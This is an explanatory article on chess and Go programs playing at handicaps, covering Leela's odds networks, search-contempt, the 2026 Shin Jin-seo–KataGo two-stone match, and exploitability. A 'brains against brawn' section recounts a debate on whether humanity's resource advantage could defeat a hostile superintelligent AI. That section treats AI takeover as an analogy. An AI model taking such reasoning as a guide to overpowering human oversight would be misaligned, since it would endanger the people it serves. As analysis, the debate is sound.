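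To change the policy as well, the developers trained an existing network further on odds games. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes knight-odds games between Leela with contempt and a program that imitates strong human play. Leela could therefore learn from mistakes closer to human ones than those made by KataGo's weaker copy. The developers concentrated on knight odds, especially the opening, but also began to use the network for rook, queen and queen-for-knight odds, where they expected it to help. Leela's results against grandmasters improved markedly, though they still depend on how closely the imitation program plays like real opponents.

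Even with these changes, searching more positions could make Leela play worse. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) reports that Leela's performance at queen odds peaked at around 800 visits a move. Its operators therefore limited the search to about 800 visits for queen odds, 10,000 for rook odds and 20,000 for knight odds. A deeper search is better at finding the opponent's correct reply and gives that reply most of the visits. In the earlier Go example, this is like raising Black's chance of finding the answer from 70 per cent towards 100. The sharp move then looks worse, and the program returns to the style it uses in even games.

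Joshi's method, search-contempt, stops the simulated opponent from improving. At positions where it is the opponent's turn, the search works normally for a fixed number of visits, then keeps choosing replies in the same proportions. For instance, if a good reply received six of the first ten visits and a mistake received the other four, later visits continue to split 60 to 40, even if further search shows that the mistake loses. The odds-giver's own moves still benefit fully from the deeper search.

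Joshi compared the two kinds of search at queen odds against one fixed opponent:

| Visits per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

At 20,000 visits, the gap is nearly 450 Elo if we treat the percentages as scores. Search-contempt still gains about 365 Elo over ordinary search at its best setting. The improvement against people online was smaller, around 150 Elo. This fits Kaufman's warning that gains against programs may not fully carry over to people, though the online games also used different handicaps and opponents.

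### What a handicap result measures

A program's score at a handicap depends on both its general strength and how well it adapts to an opponent who makes mistakes. Joshi's ordinary search at 20,000 visits would normally be stronger in even games than the same search at 800, but it did worse at queen odds. A tester who used only the larger search would have underestimated how well the program can play at odds. A good score is also hard to interpret, because the program may evaluate positions better or may only be better at predicting which moves its opponent will find difficult.

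A tester could measure how much the adjustment for a weaker opponent contributes by having the same people play the same program at the same handicap, with the adjustment on in some games and off in others, and comparing the scores. If a match uses only one configuration, readers need to know the network, the number of visits or the time limit, and the contempt or PDA setting, including whether the program chose it automatically. Shin's two wins in three games against KataGo in July 2026 mean something different if KataGo played as though Shin were its equal than if its developers had tuned it to give a professional two stones.

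## The 2026 two-stone match between Shin Jin-seo and KataGo

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo two games to one in Seoul, with two handicap stones in every game. Professionals had often played strong programs at this handicap, but only casually or for practice. Morse told Lantz that none of those games was played as a match or for serious prize money.

### Conditions

Shin placed two black stones and KataGo, as White, moved first with half a point of komi. This left Shin about 18.5 points ahead. He had five hours for each game, followed by 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds for every move and could not calculate while Shin was thinking.

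The Guangzhou newspaper Yangcheng Evening News, in *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), reported that KataGo ran on four Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics cards. It also reported an unusual rule that let a player resign only when more than 30 points behind or after losing a large group. Kang Seong-jeon (2026), in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, called the program the highest-specification Go AI in existence, but that description doesn't identify which of KataGo's many networks played.

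The time rules also handicapped KataGo, possibly by a lot. Game 2 lasted about 4 hours 50 minutes and 290 moves. KataGo spent at most 48 minutes on its 145 moves, so Shin thought for about four hours, or 100 seconds a move. If KataGo had also been able to think during Shin's turns, it would have had up to six times as long for each move, although some of that time would have gone to replies Shin didn't play. Six times as long is about 2.6 doublings, which would be worth roughly 390 to 650 Elo at the KataGo site's figure of 150 to 250 per doubling. The real gain against a person is probably smaller, because the figure comes from games between KataGo networks and extra search usually helps less when the search is already deep.

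### The three games

| Game | Date | Moves | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 July | 245 | KataGo won by resignation |
| 2 | 19 July | 290 | Shin won by 4.5 points |
| 3 | 21 July | 221 | Shin won by 11.5 points |

These details come from Korean newspaper articles: Lee Bok-jin's *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* (2026) for game 1, Cheon Byeong-hyeok's *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (2026) for game 2, and Seoul Shinmun's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026) for game 3. Other accounts of game 2 differ. The Yangcheng Evening News article *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) gives it 299 moves, perhaps because it counts moves on neutral points at the end. *The World’s Most AI-Like Go Player Just Beat AI*, a blog article from Live in the Future, dates the game to 20 July, but both newspapers had reported the result on the 19th.

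On move 3 of the first game, KataGo played a three-space high approach. An approach is a move towards an opponent's stone in a corner, and players usually place it closer to that stone. Shin said afterwards that the move made all his preparation useless and that he felt like asking to restart the game. He had hoped to keep a lead of about 13 points through the middle game and then hold on until the end.

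According to the Yangcheng Evening News, Shin then played cautiously and avoided fights. He made no clear mistake in the opening, but his lead slowly shrank. On move 90 he made a slight error, which KataGo punished immediately, and he had to try to kill a white group in the centre. The group survived. Shin took bigger risks to catch up, until he had two large groups in danger and could save only one. He resigned after losing the other. Morse, recalling Shin's interview, says the strange opening move led Shin to expect moves designed to exploit him, so he played too defensively and then felt he had to attack too hard to make up for it.

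In game 2, Shin chose the flying knife, one of the longest and most complicated joseki (standard corner sequences that players study in advance). It let him fill a large part of the board with moves he already knew. Suppose he has 110 moves to make and a lead of 18.5 points. He stays ahead if he loses less than about 0.17 points a move on average. If he knows 25 of the moves by heart and loses nothing on them, the limit for the other 85 rises to about 0.22 points a move, nearly 30 per cent more.

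Morse suggests that KataGo entered the sequence because it predicted that a weaker opponent would make mistakes, and that this prediction did not account for people memorising joseki. This explanation holds only if KataGo was using its setting for weaker opponents. Without that setting, it could have played the same moves because it rated the result as about even, and there would have been little reason for it to avoid using up space on the board.

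KataGo attacked strongly in the middle game, and Shin said that at one point he thought he would lose. He found the right reply and then played the endgame accurately. Cheon describes him as the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game.

In game 3, KataGo changed its opening again, starting with an ordinary corner move. The players then competed mainly for territory, without a fierce fight in the middle game, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). In Kim Eun-young's *신진서 “AI를 이긴 것이 아니라… 격차를 줄였다는 확신”* (2026), Shin said he felt confident before move 100 because the outlines of the territories seemed unlikely to change much.

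Morse thinks Shin deliberately gave up many of the points he lost in this game to simplify the position. Suppose one move leaves Black 12 points ahead with nothing left to fight over, while another keeps a 15-point lead but carries a one in ten chance of losing a large group. The first move is better for a player who only needs to win. Shin still needed some points in reserve because he was also losing small amounts by accident.

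### KataGo's third move and its handicap setting

It is unclear whether KataGo was using its handicap setting, which makes it play as though it searches more deeply than its opponent. When Morse saw move 3 of game 1, he assumed the setting was on, because a stronger player often chooses unusual moves to take the opponent out of familiar positions. In the interview, however, he treats the setting as off, or at least turned down, and says the sponsors may turn it on for the next match.

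If the setting was off, move 3 is hard to explain. KataGo's search includes a little randomness, but Morse considers it extremely unlikely that this alone produced the move. He talked with KataGo's creator, David Wu, during the match but doesn't report an explanation from him.

KataGo adjusts for a handicap by default, so someone would have had to turn the adjustment off. The operators may instead have only reduced it, or used different settings in different games. A change between games would fit the strange opening of game 1 and the ordinary one of game 3, but there is no direct evidence for it.

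According to Live in the Future, Shin said after the match that KataGo won't take unlikely gambles even when it is behind. This suggests that the setting was weak or off. Some viewers became suspicious when their own copies of KataGo recommended different moves, but this is weak evidence either way. Those copies often searched for longer than KataGo did in the match, and the viewers' analysis would have left out the automatic adjustment. The configuration files from the three games would show what setting was used.

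The setting KataGo used affects what the match measured, because KataGo might do much better with a well-tuned setting, as Leela did in odds games. Morse believes a handicap-style KataGo would have made the fight in game 2 harder for Shin and could have won the game.

### Earlier games with two stones

The most extensive comparison is with FineArt, which plays professionals on the Fox Go server. It wins about 90 per cent of these games, and Morse says the rate is slightly higher against average professionals and slightly lower against the very best. When a professional wins, the margin is usually half a point or one and a half points, and rarely more than three and a half. Morse therefore finds Shin's 11.5-point win extraordinary, and suggests that KataGo was playing less aggressively than a handicap game requires.

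If Shin's chance of winning had been 10 per cent in each game, he would have won at least two out of three with a probability of

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or about 3 per cent. At 15 per cent a game, the probability rises to about 6 per cent. Shin was therefore lucky, or he had a better chance than professionals usually have against FineArt. The second explanation is plausible because FineArt's opponents have only a minute a move and little at stake, whereas Shin had five hours. He is also much stronger than most of them. But Morse's 90 per cent is an estimate from watching many games rather than a published count.

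Lee Sedol's experience also suggests that time matters. Kim Hyun-dong reports in *Can't stop AI in Go* that Lee, speaking at an event in March 2026, said he had lost to AI with two stones after retiring. Lee said he later played with unlimited time while the AI had 20 seconds a move, and barely won. These limits are close to Shin's. But Lee didn't name the program or say how many games he played, so we can't tell from his account how much the extra time helped.

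Shin's practice games make his result more surprising. The Yangcheng Evening News reported that he had never beaten an AI with two stones in training and needed three to have a chance. He told Kim Eun-young that he had chosen the two-stone handicap himself and expected it to be difficult, but had become more confident as he prepared. Preparation and slower play may explain the improvement, and so may differences in KataGo's settings.

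### Why the winning margins don't measure the gap

One tempting way to measure the gap between Shin and KataGo is to subtract his winning margin from his starting lead:

- Game 2: 18.5 − 4.5 = 14 points
- Game 3: 18.5 − 11.5 = 7 points

Live in the Future makes the same calculation but starts from 18 points, which gives 13.5 for game 2. Morse notes that a loss of only 7 points would imply that Shin could play KataGo closely in a game without komi, where Black's advantage is about 7.5 points. He doesn't believe this, with good reason.

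Players try to win rather than to maximize their margin, so the margin is a poor guide to how well they could have done. Shin could give up points to avoid complications because he started with a large lead. In an even game he would have no points to spare and would have to play the complicated positions he avoided here, so he would probably lose more points.

The risks KataGo takes when behind also affect the margin. In self-play, they could stretch a 14-point lead to an average of 20 by the end. If Shin's 18.5-point starting lead grew in the same proportion, two equally strong players would finish about 26 points apart. Shin's 11.5-point win would then be about 15 points short of what KataGo might achieve in his place, rather than 7. The proportion may differ at this handicap or with different settings, but subtracting Shin's winning margin from his starting lead could understate the gap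 by about half.

The calculation also leaves out game 1, which has no final margin because Shin resigned. If we count it as a 30-point loss, the gap for that game is 48.5 points and the average for all three games is about 23, compared with 10.5 for the two wins alone. Neither average is reliable, since Shin took desperate risks near the end of game 1, but leaving out the loss makes him look better.

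Live in the Future argues that the gap depends on style, since it shrank when Shin stopped fighting. This is possible, but the three games are weak evidence. According to the Yangcheng Evening News, he also avoided fights for most of the first 90 moves of game 1 and still lost much of his lead. Live in the Future cautions that its gap figures are rough and that a proper test would need about 30 games.

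### What two wins in three games can show

Counting wins avoids these problems with margins, but three games contain very little information. Suppose Shin has the same chance p of winning each game. A 95 per cent confidence interval includes the values of p that would not make his result too surprising in either direction. The lower limit is the value at which he would win two or more games only 2.5 per cent of the time:

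3p² − 2p³ = 0.025, which gives p = 0.094

The upper limit is the value at which he would win two or fewer games only 2.5 per cent of the time:

1 − p³ = 0.025, which gives p = 0.992

Shin's true chance of winning a game could therefore be anywhere from about 9 to 99 per cent, which would make him anything from about 390 Elo points weaker than KataGo under these conditions to about 830 points stronger. The 10 per cent that professionals score against FineArt is just inside the bottom of this range. The 99 per cent chance that the Hong Kong Economic Journal reported for Shin before the first move of game 3 is at the top. That figure was presumably a Go program's estimate of his chance if both sides played at the program's own level.

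The result still shifts the odds a little towards Shin. Someone who began by treating every value of p as equally likely should now put the chance that he is the favourite at 11/16, or about 69 per cent. If he won 20 games out of 30, the same proportion, the 95 per cent interval would narrow to roughly 47 to 83 per cent, which would still leave some doubt about which side was stronger at two stones.

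These calculations also assume that Shin's chance of winning stayed the same from game to game. He changed his approach after game 1, and KataGo's settings may have changed too.

### Why the result surprised people

Some people who follow AI had expected KataGo to win easily. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, a later version beat that one 100–0, and KataGo has kept improving for years. Shin is stronger than Lee was, but he seemed unlikely to have closed most of the gap.

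A program can win almost every even game against a professional and still be unable to give two stones. Suppose the points it gains on a professional over a game are normally distributed, with an average of 12 and a standard deviation of 6. It would win about 98 per cent of even games, equivalent to a lead of about 650 Elo. If two stones put the professional 18.5 points ahead at the start, the program would win only 14 per cent of games at that handicap. A stronger program that gains 26 points on average would win almost 100 per cent of even games and 89 per cent at two stones, so the handicap distinguishes the two programs much more clearly than even games do.

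Morse also thinks that KataGo plays close to perfectly. He is fairly confident that it is within one full stone, or 14 points, of perfect play, and would be surprised if a perfect player with no special knowledge of its weaknesses gained more than about 7 points against it. If he is right, even large improvements in its rating could be worth few points on the board. He bases these estimates partly on how narrowly strong programs beat one another, but such games can't rule out larger errors that the programs share.

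### Shin's advantage and what he made of it

Shin had far more information about KataGo than the program could have about him. KataGo is open-source, so he had been able to study its moves for years and memorise its replies in the flying knife. He prepared for a particular opponent, as an adversary does, but he used what he learned to play well and keep the game simple. Morse says that known adversarial tricks, such as the cyclic attack, played no part in Shin's wins.

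Observers disagree about where KataGo was stronger. Most assume that programs win mainly by calculating better, which would explain why Shin avoided fights. Morse thinks that Shin read sequences more accurately than KataGo in all three games, and that KataGo's advantage was better judgement. For example, Shin might correctly read two sequences, one leading to an 8-point win and the other to a 9-point win, but be unable to tell which is better. KataGo's estimates are usually more accurate, and these differences add up over a game. This is one expert's opinion, and KataGo might have read more accurately with more than 20 seconds a move.

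Shin told Kim Eun-young that he didn't consider the match a victory over AI, and that its main value was to convince him that people could narrow the gap. He said that games without a handicap are still too hard, however well a person plays. He called game 1 the hardest and game 2 the most memorable. In his view, players should try to understand AI rather than copy it. After game 3 he also said that he would like to try again with a smaller advantage, according to Edaily's *"AI 흉내보다 내 바둑 뒀다"...카타고 2연승 거둔 '인간 최강' 신진서* (2026).

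The sponsors hope to hold a match every year. Hong Beom-jun, who heads one of the sponsoring companies, has announced another for 2027, and Live in the Future reports that the organisers want to make the contest more even. Morse expects them to keep the two stones but let KataGo think on its opponent's time and turn on its handicap setting. If Shin wins again, they might try a game without handicap stones or komi. Changing both settings at once would make KataGo harder to beat, but a KataGo win would not show how much each change had contributed.

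## Grandmasters against chess programs that start a piece down

In 2020, a grandmaster with an extra knight easily beat one of the leading chess programs. By 2025, Leela was winning blitz matches against some of the world's best players after giving them a rook. The table lists the main results. A time limit of 3+2 means the human had three minutes for the game plus two seconds a move. The last column converts each score into a rating lead for the program with the Elo formula, so a negative number means the program could not make up the handicap.

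| Date | Program and opponent | Handicap | Time limit | Program's score | Elo lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Komodo, David Smerdon | Knight | 15+10 | 1 of 6 | −280 |
| From 2021 | Komodo Dragon, three grandmaster matches | Knight | 15+10 | 7 of 21 | −120 |
| March 2024 | Leela (ordinary network), David Navara | Knight | 5+3 to 3+1 | 3 of 10 | −147 |
| 2024 | Leela (odds network), Aleksandr Lenderman | Knight | 15+10 | 15 of 18 | +280 |
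| December 2024 | Leela (odds network), Awonder Liang | Knight | 10+5 to 3+2 | 9.5 of 14 | +130 |
| May 2025 | Leela (odds network), Hikaru Nakamura | Knight | 3+2 | 14 of 16 | +338 |
| June 2025 | Leela (odds network), Hikaru Nakamura | Rook | 3+2 | 9.5 of 14 | +130 |
| November 2025 | Leela (odds network), 17 players in Jerusalem | Rook | 90+30 | 22 of 31 | +155 |
| March 2026 | Leela (odds network), Jeffery Xiong | Queen for knight | 3+1 | 14 of 34 | −62 |

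### Knight odds against Komodo

Naphth notes that Joel Benjamin, who had advised IBM on Deep Blue, played with a handicap in his favor against the programs Rybka in 2007–08 and Komodo in 2017. Kaufman (2020), in *Komodo vs. GM Lenderman match*, recalls that the American grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman lost a rapid match to Komodo 2–1, although the program started every game two pawns down.

In April 2020, the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon played a match against Komodo in which the program started each game without a knight, alternating between the queenside and kingside knights (Doggers, *Man vs. Machine*). Many experts expected Smerdon to lose heavily, but he won 5–1 (Doggers, *Smerdon Beats Komodo 5-1 With Knight Odds*). In *Knight Slays Dragon*, Smerdon describes blundering in the opening of the first game and giving the extra piece back almost at once.

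A later version, Komodo Dragon, won 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10 against grandmasters at these odds. *Komodo Dragon vs GM Wirig knight odds match* (Picado, 2021) quotes a game record that lists Chess.com ratings of 3400 for Komodo and 2802 for Anthony Wirig, one of the grandmasters. With that lead, Komodo would be expected to score 97 per cent without a handicap, so it was clearly superhuman in the ordinary sense while it was losing these matches.

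### Navara, Lenderman and Liang

The version of Leela that played David Navara in March 2024 used a strong ordinary network with contempt, a setting that makes it treat its opponent as weaker. The same bot had just scored 92 per cent in more than 1,100 games without its queenside knight against Lichess players with an average rating of 2389. Navara beat it 7–3, although it ran on four Nvidia 4090 graphics cards. Sadler reports that Navara had prepared by playing through over 250 of its games by hand. Navara won the first two games, at 5+3, so easily that he cut his own time. He then scored 4.5 out of 6 at 3+2, but only half a point from two games at 3+1.

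Later that year, with the new network trained on odds games, Leela won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2 against Lenderman at 15+10, according to Marcogio9. Leela scored five-sixths of the points, the same share that Smerdon had scored against Komodo at the same handicap and time limit. The match was unofficial, and Lenderman reportedly began to play too fast after about ten games, so the score probably overstates Leela's strength.

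Awonder Liang, an American grandmaster rated 2687, played an official match in December 2024. Kaufman (2024), in *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*, announced a starting limit of 10+5, which Liang could change after every two games. Liang finished with 1 win, 7 draws and 6 losses, or 4.5 points from 14 games. His score was therefore 0.321, and his rating difference was

400 × log₁₀(0.321 / 0.679) = −130

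or 130 points below Leela with an extra knight. This average hides a large difference between the slow and fast games:

| Time limit | Wins, draws, losses | Liang's score | Elo difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10+5 and 8+3 | 1, 3, 0 | 2.5 of 4 | +89 |
| 3+2 | 0, 4, 6 | 2 of 10 | −241 |

The extra minutes appear to be worth 330 points, but four games are too few to trust that figure. If Liang had lost one of his three draws in the slow games, he would have scored 50 per cent in those games and the gap would be 241 points. He also played the slow games first, so tiredness may have hurt him in the fast ones.

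### The best players in the world, fast and slow

Other elite players soon tried knight odds at 3+2. One of them, Jorden van Foreest, had beaten Stockfish 2–1 in 2020 in rapid games with two extra pawns. Kaufman's tally, quoted in *Amazing results of LeelaKnightOdds-Dev* (Blass, 2024), covers Liang's ten fast games, 23 by Anish Giri and 5 by van Foreest, all three players in the world's top fifty. Leela won 27 and drew 11. Another contributor added four games from an account that was almost certainly Giri's, and the human won one of them. With those included, the three grandmasters scored only 6.5 points in 42 games.

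*GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Kaufman, 2024) describes a grandmaster with enough time to think as the ultimate test. Benjamin, then rated 2473, played eight games against Leela at knight odds in January 2025, with an hour for each game plus 30 seconds a move. Leela's search was capped, so it could reply almost instantly. Benjamin lost the fifth game, which shows that a grandmaster can still lose at knight odds with a long time limit. Kaufman later estimated that a player needs a rating of about 2600 to break even at knight odds in classical chess. If he is right, Benjamin's expected score was about one third of the points.

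At the end of that month, Kaufman (2025) reported in the same forum thread that Leela, with a higher search limit, had scored 8.5 out of 9 in 3+2 games against Fabiano Caruana, one of the world's strongest players.

Hikaru Nakamura did somewhat better in May 2025, when he played 16 games against Leela at knight odds and 3+2. He won the first, drew two and lost 13 (Kaufman, 2025, *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*). Top-fifty players had previously scored 4 per cent in 80 games against the same version, without a win. Nakamura always had Leela play without its kingside knight, which is a slightly smaller handicap than playing without the queenside knight, and he talked to his audience during the games. Kaufman guessed that Nakamura would be about level with Leela at 10+5.

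In June, Nakamura played at rook odds instead and lost 9.5 to 4.5, with two wins and five draws. He had expected the larger handicap to help more, according to *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025). He also had White in eight of the 14 games, which added to the handicap. He drew a match at queen odds in bullet chess, where players have only a minute or two for the whole game.

The same discussion contains three games by Pablo Restrepo, an amateur with a Lichess rating of 2082, who drew with Leela at rook odds and 3+2. Restrepo locked the pawns and then moved the king back and forth between two squares until the game was drawn. Leela often accepts a repetition when it is still behind. A draw may therefore be poor evidence of who was playing better, and a weak player who is content to draw can get a good score.

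### Rook odds with 90 minutes to think

On 29 November 2025, 19 players met at a chess club in Jerusalem to play Leela for prize money, with 90 minutes a game plus 30 seconds a move. Supervision made computer help much less likely than in online play. Leela gave rook odds in 31 of the 38 games, against opponents with an average rating of 2166. It won 18 of those 31 games, drew 8 and lost 5, for a performance rating of 2321, slightly above the 2300 required for the FIDE Master title.

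Leela played at blitz speed on one or two home computers, one of which ran up to 12 games at once. Kaufman, writing for Leela Chess Zero, says the field was probably stronger than its ratings because 12 of the 17 players at rook odds were between 12 and 23 years old. Leela also won both its games at knight odds, including one against the highest-rated player present, an international master. At two-knight odds, it won one game, drew three and lost one.

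The human winners usually simplified into endgames. Leela won through long complications in which its opponents eventually missed something, although masters could usually have found the right moves with enough time. Kaufman found that nobody won with a Lichess accuracy score below 97 per cent, while some players lost with 90 to 92. A losing player's score has to be lower, because Lichess calculates accuracy from how much each move reduces a player's chance of winning, and someone who starts a rook up and loses has thrown away a nearly certain win.

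### The 2026 challenges

In March 2026, Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to win a 30-game blitz match against Leela at queen-for-knight odds. With time limits of 3+0 or similar, Leela scored over 86 per cent in the first 300 games, most of them against international masters. Kaufman then allowed a time limit of 3+1. The American grandmaster Jeffery Xiong won the prize several days later with a score of 20–14. Felix Xie came closest of the others, scoring 25–32.

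Xiong had lost more games than he won on his first day. He told Kaufman that practicing bullet games at full queen odds had helped a lot. People can therefore learn to play against Leela, and a player's first few games may make the program look stronger than it would if the player had prepared longer.

The next challenge began on 21 March and used two-knight odds at 3+0. To win the prize, a player needed at least ten wins and more wins than losses overall. Kaufman wrote for Leela Chess Zero that he expected only one of the very best blitz players to manage it. However, the international master Kacper Drozdowski had just beaten Leela convincingly at these odds in test games at 3+1, which he had not managed at queen-for-knight odds. Leela may be easier to beat without its knights partly because it takes more risks when it still has its queen.

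### Do blitz results prove anything?

Christopher Whittington, a chess programmer since 1980, argued in *Queen for Knight challenge* (2026) that the results of these blitz games prove nothing because people overlook simple things so easily at that speed. He asked for games of 30 minutes to an hour. Kaufman answered that titled players rarely agree to long games for small prizes, and that long games make cheating harder to detect. He compared a strong grandmaster at 3+1 to an ordinary 2200 player at 30+10, and expected any bot's rating to be several hundred points lower at long time limits.

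The other results support that estimate. Besides Liang's slow games, an anonymous Israeli grandmaster scored 4.5 out of 9 at knight odds and 15+5, when the world's top players were scoring about 15 per cent at 3+2. At rook odds, Leela's performance rating was 2909 in blitz against top-fifty players but only 2321 in Jerusalem. Leela moves fast at every time limit, so nearly all the extra time in slower games goes to the human.

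Whittington's objection therefore applies to any claim that Leela can give the best players a rook in serious chess. By Kaufman's estimates, a player rated about 2400 should score evenly against Leela at rook odds with 90 minutes, and a strong grandmaster should beat it. But Leela's results in Jerusalem are hard to dismiss as accidents of fast play, because players of master strength lost more than half their games with an extra rook, even though they had plenty of time and money was at stake.

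### What changed between Komodo and Leela's odds network

Komodo and the ordinary version of Leela were already superhuman, so reaching that level doesn't explain the improvement at odds. Changes in time limits don't explain it either. At knight odds and 15+10, Komodo Dragon was 120 Elo below its grandmaster opponents, while Leela's odds network was 280 above Lenderman. At 3+2, Navara's score put him 191 points above the ordinary network. Liang, who had almost the same rating, was 241 points below the odds network, which makes a difference of 432 points between the two networks.

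Navara and Liang played only 16 games between them at 3+2, but luck is unlikely to explain the difference in their results. Liang, Giri and van Foreest won one game in 42 against the odds network. Even a grandmaster with a one-in-ten chance of winning each game would win four or more out of six, as Navara did, only about once in 800 such matches. Navara's careful preparation may account for some of the difference. Kaufman also kept adapting Leela's opening book, its set of prepared first moves, to human opponents.

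Better hardware can't explain the swing either. The version that lost to Navara ran on four graphics cards. The odds network did better even though its search was capped, at 20,000 visits a move against Benjamin, so it probably examined far fewer positions. Nakamura's rook match did follow an upgrade to a newer graphics card, but Kaufman thought this made only a modest difference. Joshi's tests at queen odds showed that searching more positions can even lower Leela's score.

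This leaves the training for odds, which may have made Leela better at setting problems that people fail to solve or better at judging positions with missing pieces. Some evidence supports each possibility.

Conventional programs are poor at setting problems because they assume that the opponent will find the best reply. In the discussion of Liang's match, Uri Blass, who later organised the Jerusalem event, recalled that the Soviet program Kaissa once gave up a rook to avoid a checkmate that its opponent might have missed. Blass gave a similar test position and found that Komodo Dragon still makes the same choice. Against a person, allowing the mate is the better gamble, since the game is lost anyway without the rook. The odds network regularly takes such chances. A Lichess article shows it retreating a knight to avoid an exchange, which an equally strong opponent would probably punish, and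 choosing pawn structures that people have little experience of.

The ordinary networks also misjudged some positions. Leela Chess Zero reports that their play got worse quickly as more pieces were removed, especially bishops. They played as if the missing bishops were still there and neglected the weaknesses in their pawns. Training on odds games could correct such errors, which would help against any opponent.

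Kaufman thinks the odds networks are also better than normal programs at giving odds to conventional programs, though he has mainly tested them against bots that imitate people. Some of what they have learned is sound against any opponent, such as avoiding even exchanges when behind, because a deficit of 9 to 8 is easier to overcome than one of 5 to 4.

At knight odds, the ordinary networks still played reasonably well, so most of the improvement probably came from setting problems for opponents. With a queen or several pieces missing, better judgement may have contributed more. Matches against people can't separate the two effects, because both raise the score.

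### Brains against brawn

The gap between the two kinds of program has also affected a debate about how far intelligence can make up for fewer resources. In *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal (2023), who was rated around 1100, describes playing Stockfish 14 at various odds. The Elo formula predicts that titotal would win about one in 1.3 million games without a handicap. With an extra queen, titotal won nine out of ten.

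Against the program, titotal played safely and exchanged pieces. At queen odds the human starts with 39 points of material against 30, an advantage of 30 per cent. If both sides exchange all their knights and bishops, the totals become 27 and 18, an advantage of 50 per cent, and there are fewer pieces left to set traps with. At odds of two bishops, titotal won two games out of four. At rook odds, titotal needed about 20 games to get a draw and another 30 to get a win, and at knight odds titotal always lost.

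titotal used these results to answer a comparison by Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles had likened humanity fighting a superintelligent AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster: the details of the fight don't matter, because the weaker side can't expect to win. titotal replied that an amateur with an extra queen can expect to win, and that there is always some advantage in resources that greater intelligence can't overcome. If people discovered a hostile AI early, they might have such an advantage. titotal accepted that the games don't show how large it would need to be, since the real world offers secrets, new technology and betrayal, all of which favour the more intelligent side.

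Several readers objected that Stockfish was the wrong opponent, because it searches for the best move against perfect replies and its developers had not designed it to play without a queen. titotal had already remarked that a grandmaster might do better than Stockfish when giving odds, by choosing traps that a particular person would fall into. Some readers predicted that a program trained to exploit human mistakes would do much better, and Leela's odds networks did.

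Rough estimates put Leela well ahead of Stockfish at the same odds. titotal's scores imply that Stockfish performed at about 720 without a queen and 1780 without a rook. In Jerusalem, Leela performed at 2321 without a rook. Without a queen, the ordinary Leela with contempt had a rapid rating of about 1800 on Lichess in early 2024, according to Leela Chess Zero. By the end of 2025, Kaufman thought that a person needed nearly the strength of an international master to break even with Leela at queen odds in blitz. These figures come from different rating lists and time limits, and titotal played only a few games. But the gap at queen odds is well over 1,000 points, probably too large for those differences to explain.

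One later reviewer concluded that Leela had severely undermined the post's main result, and others doubted that much could be learned from chess about conflicts outside it. Another reader thought the general claim was too obvious to need an experiment, since a large enough advantage will beat any opponent. Leela's results changed the estimate of how large that advantage must be. An extra queen is plenty for an amateur against Stockfish but not against a program trained for odds, so a test with one strong program can greatly underestimate what a better-adapted one could do with the same pieces.

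Humans can beat even Leela if the handicap is large enough. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an analysis of its games on Lichess, covers handicaps as large as a queen and two rooks. A reader who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess in total reported beating Leela after about nine attempts when it started without its knights and bishops. The analysis gives several reasons why the online statistics probably overstate Leela's strength. People who win consistently tend to stop or choose a smaller handicap, while those who lose keep trying. Many players also copy Leela's speed, so they think less than they would against a person. Because the games are unrated, players may also resign positions they would otherwise have played on.

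## Training an opponent to find a program's errors

A person who takes a handicap still tries to play good Go or chess, but an adversary only has to beat one particular program. A normally bad move is useful to the adversary if it leads that program into a mistake. Since 2019, researchers have trained programs to find such moves.

### Best response and exploitability

The best response to a fixed program is the way of playing that gets the highest average result against it. Exploitability is the amount by which that result exceeds the result of perfect play:

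exploitability of v = (highest u(b, v) over all opponents b) − u*

Here u(b, v) is the average result of opponent b against program v, counting a win as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. The value u* is the result when both sides play perfectly. If the players take each colour equally often, u* is 0 because either colour's advantage cancels out. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) gives a formula that averages over the players, which is equivalent for a program that plays both colours. Exploitability is zero only at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

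For example, suppose a program plays rock 50 per cent of the time, paper 30 per cent and scissors 20 per cent.

| Opponent always plays | Opponent wins | Opponent loses | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 20% | 30% | −0.10 |
| Paper | 50% | 20% | +0.30 |
| Scissors | 30% | 50% | −0.20 |

A mix of the three options can't do better on average than the best single option, so the best response is to play paper every time, and the program's exploitability is 0.30. A program that played each option a third of the time would have an exploitability of zero.

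The best response to a program can be a poor strategy against other opponents. An opponent that always plays paper loses every game to one that always plays scissors, so its exploitability is 1, the maximum. A tester who tried only rock and scissors would miss the program's weakness, because the program comes out ahead against both.

In small games, a computer can find the best response by checking every possibility. *NashPG* (2025) reports exact figures for Kuhn and Leduc poker, two very small card games, by listing every situation a player can face. The largest game in which anyone has done this may be a two-player form of Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes, which has about 10^14 decision points. Go has about 10^170. Fixing the program's replies reduces the number of possible games, because only the opponent's choices then multiply, but it still leaves far too many to check. Even an opponent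 with just two options on each of 100 turns could play about 10^30 different games.

Testers of Go programs therefore have to train an opponent and see how well it does. The opponent's result is a lower bound on the program's exploitability, since the best response must do at least as well and may do much better.

### Earlier trained adversaries

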